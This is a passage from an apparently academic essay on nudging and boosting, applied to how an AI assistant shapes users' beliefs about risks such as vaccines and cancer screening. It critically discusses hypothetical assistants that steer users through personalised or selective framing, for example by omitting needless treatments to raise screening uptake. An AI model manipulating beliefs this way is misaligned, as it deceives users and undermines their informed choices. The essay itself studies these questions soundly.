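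Hausman gives the best reply, though it isn't aimed at Riley in particular. We put handrails on stairs because people in general are prone to fall, and nudges that guard against common mistakes are no more insulting, provided they don't single out a social group as especially bad at choosing. But a handrail doesn't stop anyone from learning to climb stairs, so the reply answers the charge of disrespect better than the worry that people will lose practice at choosing. It also depends on treating everyone alike, and an assistant may treat users differently.

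### Nudges made for one person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in *'Hypernudge': Big Data as a Mode of Regulation by Design* (2017). A hypernudge uses data about a person to adjust what she sees, then observes what she does and adjusts again, whereas a cafeteria shows every customer the same shelves. Yeung's examples include search results and social media feeds. An assistant that remembers past conversations could go further by learning that one user trusts numbers, another trusts stories about patients and a third stops reading after two sentences, and wording its answer on the vaccine to suit each of them.

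Personalisation can be useful, since a nurse and a frightened teenager may need different explanations of the same risk. But it weakens the best reply to the first premise of the detectability argument. If every user gets a different answer, a journalist who asks forty test questions may learn little about what anyone else sees. Yeung doubts that privacy notices and consent forms are sufficient safeguards, and it is hard to see how a person could give informed consent to a method that changes every time she uses it. Personalisation could also produce the unequal treatment that Hausman's reply rules out. For example, an assistant might give both figures to users who write like graduates and only the reassuring one to everyone else.

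A defender could say that opting out is easier in a conversation than anywhere else, because the user can just ask for the case against a claim or for a number to be framed the other way. This is an advantage over a leaflet, but it helps only if she knows that another framing exists. A cafeteria customer can still see the cake behind the fruit, whereas a chat user doesn't see the alternative wording until she asks for it. A setting that always shows risks framed both ways would be a better opt-out, because she would have to think of it only once.

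In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) list six questions for deciding whether nudging is suitable, and they consider nudging questionable if the answer to any of them is yes. They had public policy in mind, but the table applies their questions to a commercial assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

| Question | Answer for a commercial assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Are people's goals uncertain? | Partly. Most users want the truth, but some also want comfort, or want to know the worst. |
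| Do goals differ markedly between people, or conflict within one person? | Yes, with so many users. |
| Must the nudge be hidden to work? | Apparently not for defaults. Probably to some extent for wording. |
| Are there choice architects or governments that aren't benevolent? | Yes, somewhere. Other businesses can build on an assistant, and governments can put pressure on its developer. |
| Can the private sector create toxic choice architectures? | Yes, and the assistant is itself a commercial product. |
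| Is the aim to foster general and lasting behaviours? | No, if the aim is one true belief about a vaccine. Yes, if it is better judgment. |

Nudging by such an assistant is clearly questionable by this standard, but so is almost any nudge in a market economy, since private companies can always create toxic choice architectures. Herzog and Hertwig also favour boosts, so their strict test isn't surprising. The questions about goals, secrecy and lasting effects are more useful because their answers vary between nudges. An assistant that puts an allergy warning in bold does fairly well on these questions, because nearly everyone with an allergy wants to know, users can see the bold type, and the warning only has to work once. Reassuring wording for every vaccine does worse, especially for a user who wanted to hear about the worst cases. Personalisation might help the assistant suit users' different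 goals, but it would also make the nudge harder for outsiders to detect.

### Written rules on influence

Developers have begun to limit this kind of influence. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It lists psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and the omission of relevant facts or viewpoints as possible forms of steering, which covers much of what an epistemic nudge does. But a developer could argue that helping people believe the truth about vaccines isn't an agenda, in which case the rule would permit the reassuring wording.

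Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is a similar document. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and warns that nudging by a model with so many users could have an outsized effect on society. But it allows Claude to choose what to emphasize and to frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead. For instance, if someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were at the time, without pretending that nothing could have been done. This seems right, but it's not obvious how to distinguish compassionate framing from reassuring a nervous patient about a vaccine.

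Anthropic also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test should catch the flattering answer from the earlier example, since few people would want to admit, "I called you intelligent so that you would agree with me." It is less good at catching benevolent nudges, because a developer who sincerely believes that positive wording helps people would be comfortable disclosing it, and could pass the test without telling any users.

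The law is narrower than either document. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The prohibition applies even if the distortion was not the developer's objective. Another clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

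Reassuring wording about a safe vaccine is almost certainly legal under this rule because it is unlikely to cause significant harm, but deceptive wording that persuaded people to take a dangerous vaccine might be illegal. The rule covers behaviour and harm, not belief, so an assistant could leave millions of people with a mistaken view of a vaccine and probably still comply if nobody acted on it.

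## What counts as a boost

A developer worried about these problems could teach users to weigh the evidence themselves instead of looking for persuasive wording. That would be a boost, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff define as an intervention that targets people's competences rather than their immediate behaviour. The competence can be specific to one field, like keeping business accounts, or useful almost anywhere, like understanding statistics. A boost can teach a person a procedure or change her surroundings by putting information into a form she can reason with. Herzog and Hertwig add that the competence should help people make informed choices that fit their own goals, preferences and desires.

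Boosts tend to teach people how to do something. For example, one training course taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in two separate drawers, and to leave an IOU whenever they moved cash between them. This improved their financial practices more than a conventional accounting course did. Facts, such as the less familiar symptoms of a heart attack, can also count if it's clear what to do with them. An assistant would be boosting users if it showed them how to look up what others say about a website, but hardly if it just told them not to believe everything they read.

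### Seven differences from nudges

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff list seven dimensions on which the two approaches differ:

| Dimension | Nudging | Boosting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Behaviour | Competences |
| Research behind it | Studies of people's systematic errors | Studies of what people can do, or learn to do, within their limits |
| How it works | Changes the setting of a choice so that weaknesses such as inertia push people the right way | Builds skills, knowledge or decision tools, or changes the setting to support them |
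| Picture of the mind | A fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one | Mental processes that people can improve |
| Reversibility | Behaviour goes back to what it was when the nudge stops | The effect should outlast the boost |
| Ambition | Repair a serious mistake in a particular setting | Equip people for a whole field, or more widely |
| Ethical implications | May threaten autonomy and transparency | Must be open, and people can refuse it |

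The table overstates the contrast because it compares only the two extremes, leaving out nudges that inform people, such as warnings, and boosts that help only for the moment. The dimensions also overlap, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff acknowledge. *A reply to Luc Bovens*, a later defence of the distinction, mentions only three differences: what each approach targets, how much it assumes people's thinking can change, and which values it expresses.

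The difference in targets is the easiest to see. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Conversation with Ralph Hertwig*, Hertwig contrasts a school cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level with the food writer Michael Pollan's rule that you shouldn't eat anything your great-grandmother wouldn't recognize as food. The arrangement of the shelves helps only in that cafeteria, but you can apply the rule in any shop. (It isn't a perfect rule, since many great-grandmothers would have recognized lard but not tofu. A boost can teach people a bad method as well as a good one.)

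For an assistant, the equivalent contrast is between what a user believes about one vaccine and how well she can assess any medical claim. A user might learn to read risk figures well, apply the skill to made-up figures, and wrongly conclude that the vaccine is dangerous. The boost still worked, because it was meant to teach her the skill. Developers who would call it a failure because she didn't end up with the belief they wanted were really trying to change her belief.

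Reversibility is meant to be a practical test. A successful intervention was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour when it stops, and more likely a boost if they don't. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff make an exception for nudges that people meet repeatedly. Someone who has picked up fruit in a rearranged cafeteria every day for a year may keep doing so after the cakes return to eye level. They say the nudge has then become a boost, but that seems too generous, because a habit of taking fruit is not obviously a competence.

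The test is even less reliable for beliefs. If an assistant tells a user once that 999 people in 1,000 have no severe side effect from a vaccine, she may still think it is safe a year later, though nobody has repeated the wording and she has learned nothing about judging risks. Lasting behaviour can mislead in the same way. In a trial that Herzog and Hertwig describe, some patients with chronic pain tried an interactive simulation of the harms of opioids, while others read a summary of the figures. Nine months later, patients who had used the simulation were more likely to have cut down or quit, but they may not have become any better at judging other drugs. A better test for an assistant would be to show the user an alarming figure about another medicine, without any help, and see how she interprets it. Herzog and Hertwig likewise recommend that researchers measure the competence as well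 as the behaviour it should produce.

Boosts need people's cooperation because nobody learns a skill, such as reading risk figures, without taking part, whereas a default has its greatest effect on people who do nothing. A boost therefore has to get people's attention, which is why Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think it must be open and optional. They conclude that boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do, although critics dispute that the difference is so morally important. Because people need some ability and motivation to benefit, Herzog and Hertwig warn that boosts could favour those who are already better educated.

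It is less clear that a boost must be voluntary. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff admit that putting boosts into a compulsory school curriculum would restrict pupils' autonomy, which implies that something can be a boost even when people can't refuse it. Similarly, an assistant might withhold its answer until the user had finished a short lesson on statistics. The lesson would work only if she paid attention, but she wouldn't have agreed to it in any meaningful sense.

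### Two views of bounded rationality

The contrast between nudges and boosts arose because two research programmes drew very different conclusions from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued that people decide with limited time, information and computing power, so they look for options that are good enough instead of working out the best one.

Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics-and-biases programme measured people's judgments against the rules of logic and probability. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman attributed such errors to a fast, automatic "System 1" that a slower "System 2" could correct but often doesn't. Researchers in the programme often compare these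 errors to optical illusions, which persist even when you know about them. If the comparison is right, teaching people to avoid the errors is mostly a waste of time, and it makes more sense to design the choices people face around them. In *Ethics of boost* (2025), the philosopher Luc Bovens remarks that this makes nudging sound cynical.

Researchers in Gigerenzer's simple-heuristics programme study the same kind of mental shortcut but don't assume that it is a defect. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that ignores some of the available information, and whether it works depends on where you use it. Suppose someone asks you which of two foreign cities is larger, and you have heard of only one. Choosing that one is sensible, because large cities are in the news more often. It would be a poor way to decide which city is further north. These researchers call a good fit between a rule and its surroundings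 "ecological rationality". Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig cite evidence that people often overrule this heuristic where recognition is a poor guide, and take longer to answer when they do, which suggests that using it isn't purely automatic.

Sometimes a simple rule is about as accurate as a complicated one. Researchers built a decision tree with four questions to identify banks at risk of failing. It flagged 82 percent of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, but also half of those that survived. A more complex statistical model did about equally well.

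The programmes also disagree about what the classic experiments show. Herzog and Hertwig point out that in the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists often gave participants repeated practice with feedback, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Heuristics-and-biases experiments mostly used written scenarios that offered little chance to learn. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer went further and argued that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory. He also argued that researchers can make apparently stable errors disappear, or even reverse, by respecting distinctions such as that between single cases and frequencies.

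Developers don't have to decide which programme is right about human nature. People might well misread a percentage at first and still learn to read it properly. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that supporters of boosting need to agree only that the relevant mental processes are malleable and worth developing, which researchers can check one skill at a time.

### Working out the chance of sepsis

The best-known example of such a skill is reasoning with natural frequencies. Herzog and Hertwig illustrate it with an outpatient clinic where 10 percent of patients over the past year had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient arrives with a high fever, chills and skin lesions. The chance of showing these symptoms is 80 percent for someone with sepsis and 10 percent for someone without it. How likely is this patient to have sepsis?

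The textbook method is Bayes's theorem, which multiplies each chance of the symptoms by the share of patients it applies to:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.47

Many people get such problems badly wrong. A typical error is to neglect the base rate, here the 10 percent of patients who have sepsis at all, and someone who did that might answer 80 percent. The problem becomes much easier if you imagine 100 patients walking in:

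- 10 of them have sepsis, and 8 of these 10 show the symptoms.
- 90 don't have sepsis, but 9 of these 90 show the symptoms anyway.
- So 17 patients show the symptoms, and 8 of those 17 have sepsis. 8 ÷ 17 is about 47 percent.

The arithmetic is the same, but the counts include the base rate. You can see, without knowing any theorem, that the 9 false alarms outnumber the 8 true ones because so many more patients don't have sepsis. Counts such as "80 in every 100 patients with sepsis, and 10 in every 100 without" lack this advantage because they omit that one group is nine times the size of the other. Someone who divided 80 by 90 would put the chance of sepsis at 89 percent.

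Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage suggested in 1995 that the mind evolved to work with frequencies observed case by case, whereas percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. That may be true, but the simpler arithmetic alone could explain why counts help.

In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested whether people could learn to make the conversion themselves. A computer tutorial taught participants to turn percentages into a tree of counts like the one above. The training took less than two hours, and about three months later the participants' performance on such problems had not dropped. Other participants learned to put the percentages into Bayes's theorem instead. According to Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, this second group did as well on new kinds of problem, but improved less at first, and its skill was less stable over time.

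A separate experiment partly supports this. Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, reports teaching 113 students to solve a problem about mammograms with either the theorem or one of three methods based on tables or counts. All the groups did equally well immediately afterwards, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the others. So using counts may help people remember the method more than it helps them learn it.

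These are good results for such short lessons, but Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that very few studies have followed boosts over the long term and few have tested them outside the laboratory. The clinic problem also includes every number you need, whereas someone who has just had a worrying test result would first have to realise that the false-alarm rate matters, and then find out what it is.

### Converting the figures or teaching the conversion

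Suppose a nursing student pastes the clinic's percentages into an assistant and asks what they mean. The assistant could draw the tree and explain that 8 of the 17 patients with these symptoms have sepsis. This is a short-term boost because it helps her reason about this case, but only while someone else supplies the tree. If she reads a leaflet the next day that gives the figures for an HIV test as percentages, she may be no better prepared to interpret them than before.

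The assistant could instead ask her to imagine 100 patients, let her fill in the branches herself, correct her mistakes and then give her the HIV test as a second problem. This would be a long-term boost if she could still use the method a month later without the assistant. The developers' intention to teach her isn't enough, since she might follow every step and soon forget the method.

Short-term boosts are much closer to nudges than the list of seven differences suggests. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig grant that converting percentages into counts is a way of framing information. They say it differs from a nudge because it helps people understand the information and doesn't push them towards a particular choice. But enabling nudges can do the same. When the assistant draws the tree, it makes the evidence the student already had about the patient easier to understand, without adding new evidence.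 Drawing the tree could reasonably count as either a short-term boost or an enabling nudge.

The ready-made tree also requires very little cooperation. People reason better with natural frequencies even without instruction, so an assistant could convert every percentage into a count without telling users. Herzog and Hertwig's claim that boosts can't "fly under" people's radar therefore seems right for the lesson but doubtful for the tree.

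### The pill scare of 1995

The same distinction applies to a simpler skill, telling relative risks from absolute ones. In 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines announced that a new generation of contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis, or dangerous blood clots. Many women gave up the pill or refused it, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The risk had doubled, but only from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. A woman who knew this might still have switched pills, but she would have known that she was avoiding an extra risk of about 1 in 7,000.

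The committee could have given a short-term boost by publishing those two figures. *Kompetenzen mit Boosts stärken*, a German-language chapter by Herzog and Hertwig, offers a long-term one, the rule of asking for the absolute risks (the original risk and the new one) whenever someone quotes a relative risk. A woman who knew this rule could have asked her doctor for the missing numbers without depending on the committee, and she could use it again for any other medicine.

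Herzog and Hertwig call absolute risks a "minimally manipulative" way of presenting information. They are less misleading than saying only that a risk "doubles", but they aren't perfectly neutral. An extra case in every 7,000 women sounds tiny, yet it comes to about 143 extra cases among a million women, which may be the more useful number for a health ministry. Absolute figures usually make a change in a rare risk less alarming, so a developer who only wanted to calm users might choose them for that reason. But they pass the test of reversing the facts, because if the doubled risk had been a good reason to worry, absolute figures would have shown women that too.

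### Educative nudges and nudge plus

Sunstein uses the term "educative nudges" for warnings, reminders and disclosures such as nutrition labels, and has written that some of the best nudges are boosts. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff agree that educative nudges largely overlap with short-term boosts, since both address a particular problem and require a little effort from people. But they deny that boosting is just a variety of nudging. Long-term boosts are meant for situations where no one has provided a label or other educative nudge. For example, no government controls how drug companies, doctors and patient groups present their statistics.

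Only some nudges also count as boosts. A label that gives a vaccine's benefits and harms as plain counts helps people understand the evidence, so it is a reasonable example of a short-term boost. A licence agreement discloses a great deal but is too long for anyone to use, so it isn't a boost. A reminder to book a second dose doesn't improve a person's understanding, even briefly, so it seems better to call it simply a nudge. The same goes for accuracy prompts.

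A "nudge plus" combines a nudge with a prompt to reflect on it. Herzog and Hertwig describe an experiment in which people ordered from an imaginary food delivery service. Of the interventions tested, the one that most increased people's intention to choose sustainable food first asked whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then made the greenest meal the default. The experiment measured only intentions, so it doesn't show what people would eat. An assistant might do something similar by asking a user whether she wants to hear both sides, then including the best counterargument by default. The question gives her a chance to think about her aims and makes the default easier to notice. But it doesn't teach her how to weigh the argument, so this is still a nudge, though a more open one than the default alone.

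### Self-nudging

Self-nudges are nudges that people set up for themselves. Someone who wants to eat less chocolate can keep it on a high shelf, just as a cafeteria can hide its cakes. The phone app "one sec" lets users choose apps they would like to open less often. It makes them wait a few seconds when they try to open one, and asks whether they really want to continue. After six weeks, users were opening the chosen apps 57 percent less and reported being more satisfied with their use of social media. These users wanted to cut down, so we can't assume that the same delay would work as well, or be as welcome, if a phone company imposed it on everyone.

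There is some evidence that choosing for oneself affects the outcome. ScienceAlert reports a 2026 experiment in which 149 volunteers tried to reduce their screen time over 35 days. On average, phone use fell further among those who chose their own target.

Herzog and Hertwig count self-nudging as a type of boost, because people learn how their surroundings influence them and how to change those surroundings. It would be more accurate to call the knowledge the boost and the self-nudge a use of it. The delay added by the app one sec might well stop working if the user deleted the app, so by the test of reversibility it looks like a nudge. Her understanding that a few seconds' delay helps her could last, and she could apply it to online shopping or late-night emails. Someone who installs the app on a friend's advice and never thinks about why it works has a useful tool but hasn't necessarily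 gained a competence.

Users could nudge their own beliefs through an assistant's settings. A user who knows she is easily frightened by medical statistics could turn on a setting that always presents risks in both positive and negative terms. If she tends to accept whatever she reads first, she could tell the assistant to ask for her own guess before it answers, or to end with the strongest argument against its conclusion. These settings count as self-nudges only if she knows what each one is for, turns it on herself and can turn it off. If the developers turned on the same setting for everyone, it would be an ordinary default, even though the assistant's answers would be identical.

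A self-nudge also needn't make anyone's beliefs more accurate. The same user might tell the assistant always to begin with the good news and to mention rare complications only if she asks, because she sleeps better that way. This self-nudge would serve her own goals, as Herzog and Hertwig require, but it might disappoint a developer who offered the settings to give users truer beliefs.

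## Whether boosts are morally different in kind from nudges

Supporters of boosting think that it stands on firmer moral ground than nudging, and that this follows from what a boost is. If they are right, a developer can answer much of the ethical question about a feature just by showing that it is a boost. The argument is Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's point about cooperation, set out in steps:

1. A boost works only if people cooperate.
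2. People can't cooperate with an intervention that someone is hiding from them, so a boost must be open about its aim.
3. An intervention that is open, and that people are free to turn down, respects their autonomy.
4. So boosts respect autonomy, which many nudges don't.

The second step is weaker than it looks. To cooperate, people must know that they are taking part in something, but they needn't know why somebody wants them to. In the film *The Karate Kid*, a boy spends days waxing his teacher's cars and painting his fence, and only later finds out that he has been learning to block punches. He cooperated fully and gained a skill without knowing what the work was for.

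### A dilemma about transparency

Sims and Müller (2019) reject the argument in *Nudge Versus Boost: A Distinction Without a Normative Difference*. They hold that no non-circular way of distinguishing boosts from nudges would let anyone infer from an intervention's type that it is permissible. Their objection is a dilemma based on whether transparency is part of the definition of a boost.

If boosts are transparent by definition, someone still has to check that an intervention is transparent before calling it a boost. The definition also makes the comparison with nudges unfair, because we could just as well define an "open nudge" as one that people know about and can refuse. For example, an employer might tell new staff, "We've enrolled you in the pension, and you can leave by ticking this box." The experiments on disclosure suggest that this nudge would still work.

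If the definition of a boost doesn't require transparency, an intervention that isn't transparent can still count as one if it builds a competence. Sims and Müller's example is abstinence-only sex education. Such a course might teach teenagers to recognise pressure and say no. These are real skills, and pupils can only acquire them by taking part. But the school may not tell pupils that the course exists to promote a particular view of marriage, and it may leave out contraception. Calling the course a boost would satisfy few people who worry about autonomy.

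A defender could answer that the course isn't a boost, because Herzog and Hertwig say that boosts help people make informed choices that fit their own goals. But this puts the moral requirement back into the definition, so again, calling something a boost can't show that it meets that requirement. A better answer is that the course combines a boost (how to refuse) with some filtering (nothing about contraception), and that only the filtering is objectionable. That describes this course fairly, but it doesn't save the argument, because the pupils' cooperation didn't guarantee that the whole course was open, as it was supposed to.

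The first step of the argument also has a counterexample, since a boost that only changes people's surroundings may not need their cooperation. Examples are the ready-made tree of counts and a clinic leaflet that gives every risk as a number of patients.

### Sorting by example and by mechanism

Sims and Müller consider two ways to distinguish boosts from nudges without mentioning transparency, by paradigmatic examples and by causal mechanisms. They think neither settles how to classify an intervention. Everyone agrees that automatic enrolment is a nudge and that a course on natural frequencies is a boost. But the two differ in several ways, including how much work people do, how long the effect lasts and how much they know about it, and the examples don't show which difference matters.

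*Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) counts longer family meals as a boost, citing a trial in which ten extra minutes at the table led children to eat more fruit and vegetables. A response, *The ethics of boost* (Bovens, 2025), points out that the children's abilities haven't improved. The parent has become better at planning meals and uses this skill to nudge the children, much as she would by serving dinner on smaller plates. The dinner therefore seems to be a boost for the parent and a nudge for the children. A teacher who learns to set up an AI assistant for her class is in the same position as the parent.

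Mechanisms look more promising. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies*, model behaviour (B) as the result of applying a rule of thumb (h), and ask what each kind of policy changes:

- Nudge: B = h(E). The environment E triggers a fixed rule, so the policymaker changes E.
- Boost: B = h(R, E). The person picks a rule from a repertoire R to suit the environment, so the policymaker adds to R.

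For example, a company that gives its staff gym membership by default changes E. Researchers changed R when they taught people "temptation bundling", which here meant listening to gripping audiobooks only while exercising. These people went to the gym 1.42 times a week, compared with 0.94 times for people given a bookshop voucher of the same value.

This test isn't circular, but some interventions change both E and R. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues cite research in which people who had received a good default became more likely to accept later defaults, even when this left them worse off. The change to their environment had taught them a bad habit. (An assistant whose answers are nearly always right might teach its users the same habit.) Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues also suspect that a nudge to save energy, repeated over two years, comes close to being a boost because it slowly changes what people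 know how to do.

The model also doesn't settle any moral question. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues deliberately set ethics aside because they want to predict which policy will work where. Their article appeared online four months before Sims and Müller's. The abstinence course adds to pupils' repertoires just as a lesson on risk does. Even if boosts and nudges worked through clearly distinct mechanisms, someone would still have to explain why the difference matters morally.

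### Who needs to know what

Grüne-Yanoff (2018) argues in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective* that both approaches are meant to benefit people by their own considered standards, but that they differ in what their proponents must show. A nudge works whether or not people understand or approve of it, so its proponent must show that they are making a mistake, that the nudge leads to something better, and that the method doesn't spoil the gain. A boost works only if people understand it, approve of it and actively take part, so its proponent can leave these questions to them.

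These questions are hard to answer from a distance. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues discuss a company that raised its default retirement saving rate from 3 to 6 percent for new hires. On average, these employees saved slightly less than those hired before the change (6.31 percent instead of 6.88). The share saving exactly 6 percent rose from 24 to 49 percent, but the share saving less than 3 percent also rose, from 5 to 15 percent, and the share saving more than 7 percent fell from 41 to 30 percent. The two groups joined the company at different times, so the default may not explain all of the difference, but whoever chose it presumably expected the average to go up.

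The same problem arises with beliefs. Reassuring wording about a vaccine helps a user who overestimates the risk but misleads one who already underestimates it, and an assistant often can't tell which kind of user is asking. Teaching users to read risk figures doesn't require the assistant to know this, so the objection about fallible judgment is weaker here.

Grüne-Yanoff (2021), in *Boosts*, breaks this protection down into three choices. Laura must choose between two drugs whose makers describe the benefits as relative reductions in risk. A lesson on converting such figures can affect her decision only if she chooses to attend it, accepts the skill it teaches, and applies that skill to these drugs. At each point she can draw on things the teacher doesn't know, such as whether she already has a method that works.

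Grüne-Yanoff grants that this makes boosts much more likely to be harmless, though not certain to be, because Laura may be wrong about what she needs. Her teacher may also be wrong. The paper's illustration converts "a 20% decrease in fatalities" into 200 fewer deaths in a population of 1,000, which would be correct only if all 1,000 people were otherwise going to die. A student who trusted that conversion would make all three choices and still become worse at reading risks.

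The 2021 paper doesn't mention Sims and Müller, but it contains a reply to the case of the redesigned environment. Grüne-Yanoff says that the boost is training people to convert figures, not favouring one format over another. On this view the clinic's leaflet isn't a boost, and neither is much of what other writers call a short-term boost. Excluding these cases seems acceptable, because the argument from cooperation never fitted them. But the abstinence course is still a boost, and if it is compulsory, its pupils have only the last two of Laura's choices.

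Another difference, which doesn't depend on transparency, may be that boosts make people harder to nudge later. Hertwig and Ryall (2020) model a policymaker whose goals don't always match those of the public. Once people learn to overcome a bias, the policymaker can no longer use it to nudge them, and so may decide not to teach them. Similarly, a user who has learned to ask "doubled from what?" is harder for anyone to frighten or reassure with a relative risk, including the assistant that taught her. A nudge gives her no such defence. A developer who relies on nudges therefore has a reason not to offer the lesson.

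The main remaining difference is in how nudges and boosts affect people who do nothing. A default or a cheerful phrase works even on a user who pays it no particular attention, but a lesson has no effect on her if she ignores it, which gives her some protection against a teacher who is mistaken or has an agenda. This supports the weaker claim that boosts are less often objectionable than nudges. Sims and Müller could accept that claim, since they deny only that calling something a boost or a nudge settles whether it is objectionable. But nobody has counted how often each is objectionable, and the textbook examples of boosts come mostly from researchers with benign aims, although a casino that teaches its customers to play blackjack properly is also boosting them.

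### People as they are or as they might be

In 2025 the journal *Behavioural Public Policy* published an exchange on whether boosting is morally superior to nudging. In Bovens's summary, nudging takes people as they are, while boosting takes them as they might be. Hertwig, Michie, Reicher and West reject this wording in *A reply to Luc Bovens* because it makes boosting sound like wishful thinking. They would say instead that nudges are resigned to human limitations, while boosts recognise a potential people already have, including a well-documented capacity to improve.

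Their article had blamed a low opinion of the public for real harm. In March 2020 British officials feared that people would soon tire of staying at home, and the government waited until 23 March to tell them to stay there. Most people then kept to the rules despite considerable hardship. This is a good example of officials underestimating the public's willingness to cooperate, but it isn't evidence that people can be taught statistics.

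Bovens's main worry is that better understanding can lead to worse health. The example is an infographic on breast cancer screening that uses exactly the format boosters recommend. It compares 200 women who have screening with 200 who don't:

| Outcome | With screening | Without screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die of breast cancer | 3 | 4 |
| Have treatment and survive | 12 | 8 |
| Have a cancer that never troubles them, and no treatment | 0 | 3 |

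Screening therefore saves one woman in 200, while three others go through unnecessary treatment. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the infographic, although its own leaflet gives both figures in words. Bovens wonders whether the NHS feared that the picture would put women off screening. Screening saves about 1,300 lives a year, and every woman who decides against it reduces that number a little. Bovens suggests that public health officials should perhaps "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

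Hertwig and his colleagues reply that the infographic omits an important number, how many women get a false alarm. They also think it unwise to let others make the trade-off for women, whether a medical industry with vested interests or well-meaning officials who overlook differences in what people want. The first objection is fair, but including the number wouldn't remove the conflict, since false alarms would presumably put off even more women. The second is stronger, because a woman who would rather accept a 1 in 200 chance of dying than a 3 in 200 chance of needless cancer treatment isn't making a mistake.

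The conflict is between understanding and health, and an epistemic paternalist aims to improve understanding. A developer who wants users to have accurate beliefs about screening therefore has no reason to prefer the vaguer leaflet. If an assistant leaves out the three needless treatments so that more women will attend screening, it is no longer trying to improve their beliefs.

Bovens also questions whether nudging is the less respectful method. Advocates of boosting count self-nudges as boosts, so on their view a man who puts his own chocolate out of reach has increased his capacities. Bovens thinks the same is true if the man asks his wife to hide it, or chooses an employer whose canteen serves healthy meals. By the same reasoning, citizens can increase their joint capacities by electing a government that nudges them, provided the nudges are transparent and easy to resist. The argument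 about governments doesn't apply to a company that makes an assistant, because its users didn't elect it. But a user can authorize particular nudges, for instance by asking the assistant to remind her of the other side whenever she sounds too sure.

### What boosts ask of people

A boost that depends on cooperation does nothing for people who can't or won't cooperate. According to Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, people must want to learn the skill, which they won't if they are happy with their present method or doubt that the new one is worth the effort. The skill must also be teachable, and people must recognise when to use it and have the time and money to do so. Where motivation is lacking, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues expect a nudge to work better. Hertwig (2017) notes that some boosts take very little effort, while others need substantial training.

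These demands could widen inequality. A confident graduate with a free evening may learn a lot from an assistant's lesson on risk, while someone reading on a phone between shifts may skip it and still have a decision to make. However, some boosts have been most helpful to people who started at a disadvantage. The training in keeping business and household money in separate drawers had its largest effects among low-skilled owners. Hertwig and colleagues describe an app with maths problems for parents to read with their children at bedtime, which enabled the children of parents with maths anxiety to catch up with their classmates. Both boosts were simple and fitted into people's existing routines, which may not be true of a statistics lesson in the middle of a medical question.

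Boosting can also shift responsibility onto individuals. Hertwig and colleagues criticise nudging for this. If obesity is seen as a failure of personal choice, a government can rearrange canteens instead of taking on the companies that sell unhealthy food. Bovens replies that boosting has the same fault. Boosts such as longer family dinners may be a good idea, but poor neighbourhoods often lack shops with fresh food, and poverty leaves people little energy for cooking. A maths app may likewise draw attention away from unequal school funding. Bovens draws on Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that policies aimed at individuals crowd out changes to the system, partly because politicians and business leaders prefer them.

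*A reply to Luc Bovens* says that boosting is one tool among many and no argument against tobacco taxes or seatbelt laws. The original article also acknowledged that competences need opportunities, since knowing that fresh air disperses a virus is useless in a building whose windows don't open. That answers the charge as it concerns boosters' intentions, but Chater and Loewenstein worry about what other people do with the idea. For a company that makes an assistant, changing the system would mean making the answers more accurate. Teaching users to catch the assistant's mistakes is cheaper, and it lets the company say that a user who relied on a false answer should have checked it.

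### Counts for every user, unasked

Suppose a developer decides that its assistant will explain every statistic in natural frequencies, whether or not the user asks. A woman writes that screening is supposed to cut her risk of dying from breast cancer by 25 percent, and asks whether to go. The assistant tells her that out of every 200 women, four die of breast cancer without screening and three with it, and that three of the 200 get treatment they don't need.

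This is a short-term boost by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's definition, but it required no cooperation, and nobody told her that the developer had chosen this format for everyone. If boosts must be transparent, the developer can't call it a boost until the assistant explains the policy. If they don't have to be, calling it a boost doesn't show that it respects her. By Grüne-Yanoff's narrower definition, it isn't a boost, because she has learned nothing about converting figures.

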